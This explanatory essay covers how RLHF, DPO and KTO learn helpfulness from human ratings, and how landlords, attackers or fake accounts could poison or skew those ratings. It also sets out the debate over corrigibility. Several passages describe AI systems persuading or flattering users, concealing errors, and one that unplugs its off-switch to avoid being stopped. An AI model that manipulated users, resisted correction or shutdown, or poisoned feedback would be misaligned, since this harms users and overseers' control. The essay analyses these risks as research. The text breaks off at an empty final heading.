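# Human Manipulation of the Feedback That Teaches AI Systems to Be Helpful

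## How AI systems learn to be helpful from human feedback

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude begins as a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. Predicting the next word on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's account of the method behind its early assistants. Developers therefore add a later training phase in which people judge the model's outputs and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they judge better. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Anyone who supplies these judgements is a rater, whether a paid worker or an ordinary user pressing a button.

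Developers rely on human judgements because nobody knows how to write a formula for helpfulness. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem for a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. A formula for success would have to work from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple one that roughly captures the goal will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted. Similarly, when a tenant asks an assistant how to recover a deposit from a landlord, a developer could reward length, politeness or legal terms, but a useless answer could have all of them.

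People can often recognise a good result that they can't define or even produce themselves. Christiano and colleagues used this ability by showing contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asking which was better. About an hour of such feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which the researchers saw no clear way to specify with a formula.

### From comparisons to scores

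Ouyang and colleagues applied the same idea to GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. They hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, then trained the model to imitate those examples. The contractors next ranked the model's own outputs, between four and nine at a time, for about 33,000 prompts. A single ranking of four outputs yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons.

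The next step turns these comparisons into a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an output and returns a single number. The usual bridge between comparisons and numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, the formula gives the probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

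The predicted probability that a rater picks one output over another depends only on the gap between their scores. With a gap of 0, the rater is equally likely to pick either output. With a gap of 1, the probability of picking the higher-scoring output is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%, and with a gap of 2 it is about 88%. Christiano and colleagues compared this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points between two players estimates the chance that one beats the other.

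In training, the developer looks for the scores that make the raters' choices most probable under the formula. The developer does this by minimising a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to each choice. If the reward model scores A 1 point higher than B and the rater chose A, the penalty is 0.31. If the rater chose B, the penalty is 1.31, and the fitting procedure pushes the two scores closer together.

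False reports change the score gap fitted at this step. Suppose 100 raters compare the same two answers to the tenant and 73 prefer A. The best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. If ten of those 73 report B instead, the gap falls to about 0.53, and if 24 do so, B comes out ahead. A real reward model fits one neural network to tens of thousands of prompts, so no single pair determines a score this directly, but each false report still pushes the fit toward the answer the rater falsely reported preferring.

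The formula allows for disagreement, and Christiano and colleagues also allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Random answers make the scores less precise but don't favour any particular output, because they fall equally on both sides, whereas a rater who lies for a purpose favours the same side every time.

### Training the assistant on the scores

In the last step, the developer trains the policy, the rule by which the assistant chooses its outputs. The assistant answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The method is practical because no human needs to look at these answers, so a few tens of thousands of rankings can replace judgements that no one has time to make. The lack of human review also makes an error in the reward model more serious, because training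 repeats the error across every prompt where it applies.

The developer does not maximise the score alone. The quantity that training maximises is

average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β is a number that the developer sets. Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to limit over-optimisation of the reward model, meaning training that pushes the score up past the point where it still tracks what raters want.

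The results explain why the method spread. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred the outputs of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, even though it had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and GPT-3 had 175 billion. But their reward models correctly predicted the choices of the contractors whose data had trained them only 72.4% of the time, and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time.

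Two later methods skip the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) builds on the fact that the ideal policy in RLHF determines each output's score, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The rest of the score is β times the logarithm of a ratio, the output's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores, so the prompt term cancels. Direct preference optimization (DPO) can therefore train the policy directly on the pairs of outputs, which makes training simpler and more stable, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). DPO makes the largest adjustments for pairs that the model ranks the opposite way from the rater. This is sensible when the rater is right, but it gives the same extra weight to a false label on a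 pair that the model already ranks correctly.

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also does not need pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed it for single outputs that someone has marked as good or bad. It computes the same kind of implied score as DPO, compares it with a reference level for the whole policy, and moves approved outputs above that level and disapproved ones below it. In their tests, KTO matched or exceeded DPO on models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. KTO is practical because single approvals are cheaper and more plentiful than comparisons, and it can use a thumbs-up directly.

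### Who supplies the reports

Paid annotators work under the most control. Ouyang and colleagues chose theirs with a screening test, gave them written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. An annotator ranks several outputs for a prompt someone else wrote, and has to guess what that person wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the guess could be wrong. Annotators remain in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, models the company released in September 2026, lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers.

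The main argument for asking ordinary users for feedback is that they know what they wanted. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, argued that expert annotators following guidelines may not share the priorities of the people who use a chatbot. Users also have more freedom than annotators. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) explains that an ordinary user chooses the prompt and the vote, while the model writes the response. Not writing the response restricts users less than it seems to, because they can ask the model for almost anything.

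When a user rates a response, the company may also train on the whole conversation. OpenAI's help page *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down allows this even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* similarly says that, after removing the link to the user's identity, the company may keep the conversation for up to five years and train on it. Removing that link protects privacy, but it probably also makes it harder to notice that fifty votes came from one person. The reward model can't detect this in any case, because developers usually pool the ratings anonymously, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that fitting one score to the pool amounts to counting votes.

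People also tell an assistant directly what they want, through an instruction, a profile or a stored memory. They write these preferences in their own words, without comparing outputs as they might when giving ratings, and the preferences can change the assistant's answers immediately, without retraining. They can also become training data later. Anthropic's help page lists custom styles and conversation preferences among the data the company may use to improve its models.

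### How companies use feedback from users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fullest public description of this process from a large laboratory. It explains an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew within days because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its written principles and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal. A false vote therefore does more damage in a system that gives votes more weight relative to other signals.

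Han and colleagues reported how much weight they gave to user feedback, in this case the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. Users do this for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, then combined it with two annotator-based reward models, one for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and one for safety (0.3). When they gave the heart model a weight of 0.1, live users left 9.7% more hearts than with a version trained without it, and at a weight of 0.3 they left 28% more. Feedback on a small minority of messages therefore changed how the chatbot behaved towards everyone.

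Han and colleagues also described user feedback as "occasionally adversarial". They kept adversarial examples in the training set, partly because a light filter had made little difference, and relied on the safety model to offset the harm. This is a reasonable defence against votes for dangerous answers, but it is much less clear that a model trained to detect unsafe text would detect votes for an answer that is merely false or that favours someone's product.

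Some companies now collect signals that users may not think of as feedback. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, published *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of DS, a teaching site for data science. The paper describes how Cursor turns users' reactions to its Composer model into reward signals and can release a retrained version as often as every five hours. Cursor measures, among other things, whether an edit survives in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied reply. Faking a kept edit takes more effort than pressing a button, but a five-hour cycle leaves little time for anyone to inspect the data, and Cursor relies on automated tests to catch a version that has got worse.

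Some developers use written principles as well as human reports in training. Anthropic aims its post-training at the values in a written constitution. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) describes starting from written principles and using signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down to teach models how to apply them. But applying a principle such as "be helpful" still requires someone to decide which of two answers to the tenant is more helpful, and in these systems that decision depends at least partly on people's reports.

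### The approximate helpfulness target

After such training, a system pursues an approximate helpfulness target, a learned stand-in for "being helpful" that is fitted to human reports and on which developers train the system to score well. In RLHF, the target is the reward model, alone or in a weighted mixture. In DPO and KTO, it exists only as the scores implied by the policy's own probabilities. These methods skip the reward model but depend just as much on human reports. Ethayarajh and colleagues call the reward model a proxy, needed because asking a human for the true value of every output would be too expensive. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fits a model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers.

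Manipulation can spoil such a target in two ways. First, people can distort their reports. The landlord in the earlier example might mark every answer that helps tenants as bad while knowing it is good. This is strategic misreporting if a rater with a real stake in the system lies to move it towards their own preference, and poisoning if an attacker plants false feedback to make the system behave as the attacker wants. Second, the AI can influence people, who then report sincerely. A tenant who receives a confident, friendly and wrong answer may believe it and press thumbs-up. This is called induced feedback.

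Both cases produce the same kind of training data, with a prompt, an answer and a mark of approval or disapproval. They need different remedies because rewarding honesty can change what the landlord reports, but the tenant is already being honest.

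## Whether an approximation of helpfulness is good enough

Any system that learns from human reports learns helpfulness imperfectly, and many of its errors do little harm. The case for worrying about people who exploit the imperfection rests on four premises:

1. Developers fit the system's target to people's reports, because they can't observe helpfulness directly.
2. Some people can change their reports to serve their own ends.
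3. The learning procedure can't tell those reports from sincere ones.
4. Training makes the system act on whatever the procedure learned.

If all four premises are true, a landlord can make an assistant less helpful to tenants by lying about which answers are helpful. The argument doesn't establish how much less helpful the assistant would become. One dishonest landlord among a million raters satisfies every premise but may have no noticeable effect. A defence against this manipulation needs to make only one premise false.

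Developers can sometimes do without people's reports. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists programmatic verifiers among the sources of reward, alongside human annotations and AI labels. A verifier is a program that checks an output, for example by running code to see whether it passes its tests, so no rater can bias the result. A program could check whether advice about a deposit cites a real statute, but not whether the advice was helpful. For requests like the tenant's, developers still depend on people's reports.

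People have no reason to misreport if they have no stake in the result, or if lying can't change it in their favor. Many paid annotators probably have no stake in most of what they rate. But ordinary users include people who sell products, campaign for causes or rent out flats, so a developer who relies on their votes has to make sure that they can't gain by lying.

A developer could also separate false reports from sincere ones with the right extra information, such as who cast each vote or which answers experts know to be correct. The standard reward model uses neither. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) pointed out that learning systems are often designed to treat an opponent's behaviour as noise, or designed as if they had no opponents. The backflip study's allowance for random answers is an example of treating such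 behaviour as noise.

The premise about training would fail if the developer pushed the system only lightly toward the target, or if the system treated the target as a guess that people might still correct. The penalty for moving away from the starting model limits how hard training pushes. The main argument for optimism, from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, depends on the system staying open to correction. Either condition would matter because of what happens when training pushes hard toward a target that is slightly wrong.

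### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Goodhart's law, as people now usually put it, is that a measure stops measuring well when it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Taller people are better at basketball on average, but the tallest people in a country are not its best players.

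Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms that produce this effect. The simplest, regressional Goodhart, needs only a noisy measure:

M = G + noise

An approximate measure of helpfulness reflects both true helpfulness and noise, so choosing answers with high scores selects for helpfulness but also for lucky noise. If the two are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an answer that scores 4 points above average is, on average, only 2 points more helpful than the average answer. Manheim and Garrabrant note that no inexact measure can avoid this. It is also the mildest way a measure can fail, because high-scoring answers are still better than low-scoring ones and a developer can discount the scores.

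Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves outside the range where the measure worked. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, and a reward model fitted to ordinary answers may score unusual ones inaccurately. In causal Goodhart, the optimiser changes something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of length. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

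Gao, Schulman and Hilton also measured the divergence by training policies against proxies for a fixed "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judgement. As they optimised harder, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score peaked and then fell. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the gold standard was itself a model, so applying the result to human judgement takes a further inference.

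*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a starker gap in a more recent experiment, which trained a legal reasoning model with a proxy that rewarded surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy score rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed close to zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. The experiment shows that training can push a model to the limit of what a bad target rewards, in this case the maximum length of an answer, without any real improvement. It can't show how often ordinary reward models go this wrong, because the researchers chose a superficial proxy.

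According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the effect of further optimisation depends on how common very large errors are compared with very good outcomes. As large errors become more common, further optimisation first becomes useless (weak Goodhart) and then harmful (strong Goodhart), because more of the highest scores go to mistakes. Deliberate false feedback is probably especially dangerous because someone who votes a thousand times for the same bad advice can create one large error.

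### When someone exploits the measure on purpose

In the fourth mechanism, adversarial Goodhart, an agent with different goals causes the collapse. Manheim's example is the energy company Enron. Some electricity markets set prices with an optimisation program whose rules are public, so an owner of power plants or power lines can work out what the program will do without breaking into it. The owner can then schedule maintenance to push prices in a profitable direction, as Enron legally did.

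Manheim and Garrabrant give a small model of how this can work. The regulator, here the developer, selects outputs with a high

M_R = G_R + X

where G_R is the developer's goal and X is something irrelevant that raises the score. The adversary, who knows this, selects outputs with a high

M_A = G_A × X

where G_A is the adversary's own goal. Suppose X is a confident tone, positive for confident answers and negative for hesitant ones, and suppose a landlords' association contributes example answers to a training set. It supplies confident answers that favour landlords and hesitant answers that favour tenants. The product is positive for both kinds, and the collection as a whole looks balanced. When the developer keeps the highest-scoring answers, however, the hesitant ones drop out, and what remains favours landlords. The association hasn't falsified a single score.

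False ratings are a more direct attack, because they change the measure itself. Manheim and Garrabrant connect the adversarial mechanism to Campbell's law, which says that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the harder others try to corrupt it. By the same logic, a false thumbs-down becomes more worthwhile as developers give ratings more weight, so people may start manipulating a feedback channel that nobody bothers to manipulate today.

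Payment can also create a motive where none existed. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. An annotator with no opinion about tenants may still have a motive to provide whatever the developer pays for, such as speed.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton didn't measure the effects of adversaries. They used the term "adversarial Goodhart" for a policy manipulating its own reward model, and they thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do this. They warned that their scaling laws might break down once models could. Their experiments also had no dishonest raters, so the scaling laws are a poor guide to how a reward model behaves when people are working against it.

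### Christiano's argument that errors get repaired

All of this assumes that the target is fixed and that the system will optimise for it regardless. Christiano, first author on the backflip study, questioned this view in *Corrigibility* (2017). He calls an AI corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built the right AI, correct its mistakes, stay informed about its behaviour and remain in control. He claims that an AI with only a roughly correct idea of what people want can still be corrigible, and that a corrigible AI's idea of what they want will tend to become more accurate.

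The argument is about what Christiano calls an act-based agent, which acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including the preference to be able to correct it. One version chooses actions by predicting how the overseer would answer "how happy would you be if I did this?" An act-based agent switches off when the overseer presses its off button because the overseer prefers that at that moment.

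The argument starts with the claim that some preferences are easy to predict. An agent can be wrong about a tenant's taste in prose, or even about the merits of a legal strategy, and still predict that the tenant doesn't want the agent to lie. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objected that this only looks easy from a human point of view. Christiano replied that judging whether a plan misleads someone is objectively fairly easy compared with inventing the deceptive plan. He also expects agents to get better at this judgment as they become more capable.

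An agent with an approximate idea of its overseer's preferences can predict that the overseer would want the approximation to improve, so it has a reason to ask questions and accept corrections. An agent that pursued its own distorted copy of the preferences would have no such reason, and the distortion would persist.

So the agent doesn't have to start in exactly the right place. Christiano calls the set of good-enough starting points a broad "basin of attraction", because systems that start anywhere inside it move towards the same good outcome. In *Act based agents*, an undated Arbital page, he compares it to a crater in which a developer only has to land. He expects the same effect when AI systems help to design their successors, since a corrigible system would want a corrigible successor.

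Christiano can therefore accept that developers fit the target to reports, that some people lie, and that the learning procedure misses the lies, and still argue that the resulting errors need not last. If false votes have taught an assistant that landlords may keep deposits whenever they like, a tenant can point to the law, and a corrigible assistant will accept the correction and help the developer find the cause of the error. Goodhart's law does most damage when a system keeps optimizing a bad measure after people have noticed the problem, which a corrigible system would not do.

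An exchange between Christiano and Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, helps to show which errors the argument covers. In a discussion of his *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Dai described an AI that is told to make money and hacks a bank, not knowing that its user thinks this wrong. Christiano called this a failure of competence too mild to push the system out of the basin. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hack to avoid correction, or weakened the channels through which people correct it. Christiano thinks an AI can more plausibly avoid such failures, because they require it to actively work against its overseer. Wrong advice about deposits would likewise be repairable, provided the assistant doesn't conceal it.

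Christiano stated several limits to his argument. It applies mostly to situations like those in training, and he proposed adversarial training (training on deliberately difficult cases) for the rest. He accepted that some small changes to a mind would take it out of the basin, and that learned corrigibility can't by itself protect against failures of learning. The last limit matters a great deal for false feedback, because RLHF has no built-in step in which the assistant checks whether its reward model is right. An assistant learns to welcome correction only as far as its training rewards that behaviour, and a dishonest rater can vote against candour and deference as easily as against good legal advice.

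### The valet and the persuaded user

*The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018) tests the idea with the example of a human helper. An ageing billionaire is dividing his estate among his grandnephews and asks a loyal valet for the family photo albums. The billionaire doesn't have time to look through them all, so the valet could change the will by putting flattering pictures of one grandnephew on top. A corrigible valet would instead bring a representative selection, or first ask which criteria the billionaire wants to use.

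Armstrong then considered harder versions of the case. In one, the billionaire claims to care only about kindness, but the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it if coaxed. In another, the billionaire is becoming senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, which he remembers inaccurately. In a third, he wants to give the money to a good charity but has only a vague idea of what makes one good, and he asks the valet to teach him. Almost any lesson would fit his vague idea, and each would lead to a different gift. Armstrong concluded that, except in simple cases, corrigibility requires working out what the person truly values. A list of forbidden tricks is not enough, because a sufficiently persuasive AI could get the same result through a pleasant conversation. He still thought moderate forms of corrigibility were useful on the way to safe AI.

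Christiano replied in the comments with a test in which the user asks the AI what it is trying to achieve in the conversation. If it says it wants the user to believe something, the user can object, and a corrigible AI will change its behaviour. If it lies, further questions are likely to expose an inconsistency unless it builds an elaborate web of lies, which would be a much more blatant failure. Armstrong answered that an AI can mislead with the truth. A manipulative valet could honestly say that the aim was to help the billionaire write his will as well as possible. The test also helps little with the charity, because the billionaire has no settled view of it for the valet to respect.

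Dai raised a problem that remains even if the AI is completely honest. Suppose it openly offers to discuss a moral question, but its understanding of moral philosophy is biased and it presents bad arguments clearly enough to make them convincing. The user asks questions, receives honest answers and ends up with a mistaken belief. If the AI still answers to the user as they were before the conversation, Dai argued, there is no basin of attraction, because nothing pulls the AI back towards the original belief. If it answers to the user as they are now, there may be a basin, but the AI can move it.

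Christiano replied, "Definitely current user," since only that gives a basin. He accepted that the AI could change the user's values, and said the aim was for it to do so in the way the user wants, leaving people no worse off than if they had reflected without it. He added that no method can rule out moral mistakes, and that a careful AI could avoid irreversible commitments in the meantime. Dai worried that small errors about how the user wants to change could compound, and that many users have no clear idea of what change they want. Christiano agreed that these were open problems separate from corrigibility, but gave them lower priority. He thought it plausible that changes in work, schooling and religion over recent centuries had altered people's values, without their endorsement, more than AI will.

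Dai's point is stronger for an assistant that learns from feedback. The assistant relies on people's reports to find its errors, but a user it has persuaded that an error is correct will sincerely report no error. Christiano's answer makes the assistant loyal to this persuaded user. That may well be the right kind of loyalty, but it doesn't restore the information about the error that the user would otherwise have reported.

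Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, returned to this problem in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), building on earlier work by Abram Demski. An AI that maximises a person's future approval has a reason to manipulate them, but one that lets the person as they are now judge each plan does not, since most people would reject a plan to brainwash them. Byrnes compares the second AI to someone who takes pride in honesty and won't deceive a person they admire, even to win that person's praise.

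The proposal helps with deliberate manipulation, though less with Dai's honest but biased teacher, whose plan the user would approve. Byrnes also describes two unsolved obstacles. The person may not understand the plan, and no person could judge the billions of plans an AI would consider, so a learned substitute has to judge them. That substitute would be another approximation of human judgement, and if developers fit it to people's reports, anyone who falsifies reports can distort it too.

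### Errors that corrections don't reach

A flaw can be corrected only if someone notices it. Jeremy Gillen's critique, *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), centres on this point. It compares AI development to building a new kind of cargo ship that can be tested only on a lake. The builders will quickly find and fix leaks, drag and poor balance. But the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and repairing the faults visible on the lake won't tell them whether it can. For that they need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake.

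Gillen expects work on corrigible AI to "run out of fuel" in the same way. Developers will fix the failures they can see, but others will appear only after an AI has learned a great deal, reconsidered its own habits and helped to redesign itself. The AI's willingness to help adds little, because the AI too can only guess what it will be like by then. The easiest fix, training against examples of the bad behaviour, can also make matters worse, because it may leave the cause in place while removing the evidence of it.

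Gillen's conclusion that this path is "near guaranteed to fail" is stronger than the argument supports. Gillen imagines ways a hidden flaw could pass every test, then estimates, at what Gillen calls a gut level, how many are plausible. Gillen acknowledges that this could overstate the risk. One reader asked why an AI couldn't flag problems as it started to encounter them, and others observed that people often change their habits and religious beliefs in stages, with doubts along the way. Gillen conceded that such gradual change can happen, but expected many of the changes to be sudden or hard to catch.

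Gillen writes about future systems, but the point about tests also applies to planted feedback now. An attacker who wants a false rating to survive will aim it at questions that testers rarely ask. A developer who finds one answer damaged this way and trains against it fixes that answer but may not know whether the same ratings damaged others.

The repair argument also depends on the AI letting people repair it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) argues that a partly learned goal will often give an AI a reason to avoid further updates, because most goals are easier to achieve if the AI keeps pursuing them. In Hudson's example, an AI gains U from completing a task and 0 if someone stops it. It can unplug its off-switch, but it loses c by doing so, where c is less than U. If U is 10, c is 1, and the person would want to stop the task, the AI gets 0 by obeying the stop request and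 10 by ignoring it. If it can't ignore the request, it gets 9 by unplugging the switch. Obeying is the AI's best option only if its goal includes obedience.

Christiano had anticipated this objection. He accepted that most goal-directed agents would protect their goals but regarded act-based agents as an exception, because the overseer also has preferences about whether the agent protects its goals. Hudson partly agrees, noting that agents whose goals extend at most one step ahead are often corrigible, though they usually perform worse. The two differ mainly over what training will produce. If it produces an agent that cares about its overseer's present approval, Christiano's argument applies. But training on user ratings could also produce an agent with a longer-term goal of earning high ratings, and that agent would have a reason to resist the developer's attempts to correct its flattery.

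As a remedy, Hudson proposes letting the AI reject updates without penalty. Each action earns the value it would have if the AI rejected updates, plus a small bonus if the AI accepts them. With a bonus of 0.5, doing the task while accepting updates earns 10.5, doing it while rejecting them earns 10, and unplugging the switch earns at most 9.5. The AI therefore does the task and accepts updates. Hudson proved that the method works under stated conditions and tested it in two small grid worlds, which are very different from a commercial assistant.

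### The honesty of the people who correct

Hudson's definition of corrigibility covers only updates that arrive through "proper channels", which the developer can define as broadly or narrowly as they like. If thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes count as a proper channel, a perfectly corrigible assistant will accept a landlord's false vote. Scott Alexander's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* discusses a general form of this problem in response to a critic who complained that researchers worry whatever an AI does. An AI that resists attempts to change its values is hard to correct, and one that doesn't resist is, in the critic's words, "easily turned evil". Alexander defends the view that AI should accept correction, which is easier to defend when the people correcting it are honest.

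Dishonest correctors can move the point that a basin of attraction leads to away from what is best for users, even when the correction process works as designed. Suppose an assistant's bias towards landlords is 6, where 0 is best for users, and each round of correction moves it halfway to the average of what the correctors ask for. If they all honestly ask for 0, the bias falls to 3, then 1.5, and keeps shrinking. If a fifth of the corrections come from landlords who ask for 10, and the rest still ask for 0, the average is 2. The bias then falls to 4, 3 and 2.5, and settles at 2. An assistant that began with no bias would also end up at 2.

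Christiano's *Act based agents* requires users, with whatever tools they have, to be roughly the intellectual peers of their AI systems, or to hand the task of correcting those systems to people they trust, such as engineers at Google. This describes a developer's staff reviewing a model reasonably well, but it describes anonymous users pressing buttons poorly. Assistance games, in which an AI treats a person's goals as unknown and learns them from the person's behaviour, raise a similar question about whose behaviour to learn from.

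Honesty isn't quite enough either, because overseers may have distorted preferences, as Dai argued in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022). Some avoid arguments against their moral beliefs, and many powerful people choose advisers who agree with them. An AI that faithfully serves such people will preserve the distortion unless human values tend to recover from error. If they do, Dai added, other approaches to alignment would benefit too, and corrigibility would lose part of its advantage.

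Christiano's argument can still hold when some raters are dishonest, if the assistant answers to an honest overseer with authority over the raters. A developer wouldn't want paid votes or a landlords' campaign to shape the assistant, and the assistant could predict that as easily as it predicts that people don't want it to lie. It could then report false ratings as it would any other error, but only if it or the developer could recognise them, and a thumbs-down from a landlord looks the same as one from a disappointed tenant.

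## What counts as manipulated feedback, and evidence that people give it

Feedback counts as manipulated if a person gives it in order to change what the system learns, and it misrepresents either what that person prefers or how many people prefer it. For example, a landlord manipulates feedback by lying when he gives good legal advice a thumbs-down, or by giving it a thumbs-down from thirty accounts. A tenant who gives the same advice a thumbs-down because they misread it or wanted something shorter is not manipulating the feedback, and neither is a bored contractor.

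Feedback counts as manipulated only if it is both false and meant to change what the system learns. A contractor who clicks at random to finish early gives false reports but doesn't care what the system learns from them. A campaigner who persuades friends to rate an assistant wants to change the system, but this isn't manipulation if the friends rate it honestly.

### Six kinds of distorted feedback

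A rater who tries to judge well but gets it wrong makes an honest error. For example, someone who doesn't know the law on rental deposits may prefer the more confident of two answers. Their rating is sincere because it reports their actual preference. Raters can also disagree honestly without anyone being mistaken. If one tenant wants a letter to copy and another wants an explanation, they rate the same answer differently.

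In careless or faked work, the rater reports a judgement they never made. They may click at random or paste in an AI's opinion. They want to earn the pay or save time, and don't care whether the developer uses the ratings.

Strategic misreporting and poisoning both involve lying to change the system, but they differ in whether the developer should give any weight to what the liar wants. A landlord who uses the assistant is one of the people it should serve, so a developer who wants to serve everyone has to consider the landlord's real preferences about how it handles disputes, even if the landlord exaggerates them. The developer owes no such consideration to a fraudster who wants the assistant to recommend a fake law firm. The remedies differ too. A better voting rule might make honest reporting the landlord's best strategy, while the fraudster's reports have to be found and thrown out. The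 boundary is not sharp, because a landlord might also want something no developer should grant, such as having the assistant misstate the law.

One person can also vote under many identities, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Even if the person votes for what they really prefer each time, they are misrepresenting how many people hold that preference.

| Kind of feedback | Is the report sincere? | What the person wants | Can the ratings alone reveal it? |
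|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Yes, but mistaken | To judge well | Only where someone knows the right answer |
| Honest disagreement | Yes | To say what they like | No, because other causes also split the vote |
| Careless or faked work | No | Pay or saved time | Partly, with many ratings from the same person |
| Strategic misreporting | No | A system closer to their own preference | Rarely, because it resembles disagreement |
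| Poisoning | No | A behaviour or failure of their choosing | Sometimes, if the attack is crude or repetitive |
| One person, many identities | Often, but the head count is false | More than one person's influence | No, this takes records of accounts and timing |

### What a split vote can hide

Suppose 60% of raters say that answer A is better than answer B. If they are all honest and careful, then 60% of them prefer A. But suppose a fraction c of the raters press a button at random, and a share p of the others prefer A. The share of votes for A is then

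(1 − c) × p + c/2

If 60% of the votes go to A and every rater is careful and honest, then 60% of raters prefer A. If half the raters are careless and vote at random, the same result means that 70% of the careful ones prefer A. If everyone is careful but a fifth of the raters are landlords who always vote for B, then 75% of the other raters prefer A, since 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. All three explanations fit the votes equally well.

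Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, showed how much even careful people can disagree. They recruited four computer science students who were keen on the subject, gave them unlimited time, and had them rate answers to open-ended questions such as how to improve the education system. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, depending on which models the students compared and which quality they judged.

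A developer who discards raters for disagreeing with the majority would therefore discard some conscientious ones. Zhao and colleagues add that a dishonest rater can take advantage of honest disagreement by asking open-ended questions, where nobody expects raters to agree.

A developer can check a rater more thoroughly with many ratings from that person. People who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are better overall, so Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing the model rankings that each user's votes imply. A rater who clicks at random will produce a ranking that matches no one else's. The check would probably miss a landlord who rates honestly on everything except deposits, and it works only if the developer knows which ratings came from whom.

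### A minority that votes sincerely

An invented case shows why the definition requires a falsehood. Ten thousand people receive an answer about deposits, either a short version (A) or a long version with legal citations (B). They include 200 members of a tenants' association, who all prefer B. Of the other 9,800, 70% prefer A. Normally 1% of users leave a rating, so the association would cast about two votes and A would win comfortably.

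The association now asks its members to rate the answer, and all 200 do. Version B gets their 200 votes and about 29 from other users, while version A gets 69. B wins with 77% of the vote, although only 31% of the users prefer it.

Every report here is sincere and everyone votes once, so the association hasn't manipulated anything. Political parties do the same when they get their supporters to the polls. The developer still gets a wrong estimate of what users want, because the 1% who normally vote and the 200 who organised are not a representative sample. The developer could correct for this by weighting the votes to match all its users, if it knew enough about them.

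The case is also hard to tell apart from cheating, because from the ratings alone, 200 members voting the same way in the same week look just like one person with 200 accounts. A filter that deletes sudden bursts of identical votes would stop that person, but it would also delete the tenants' votes. Distinguishing the two requires evidence about who cast the votes, which anonymous pooling removes.

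### Contractors who fake or sabotage ratings

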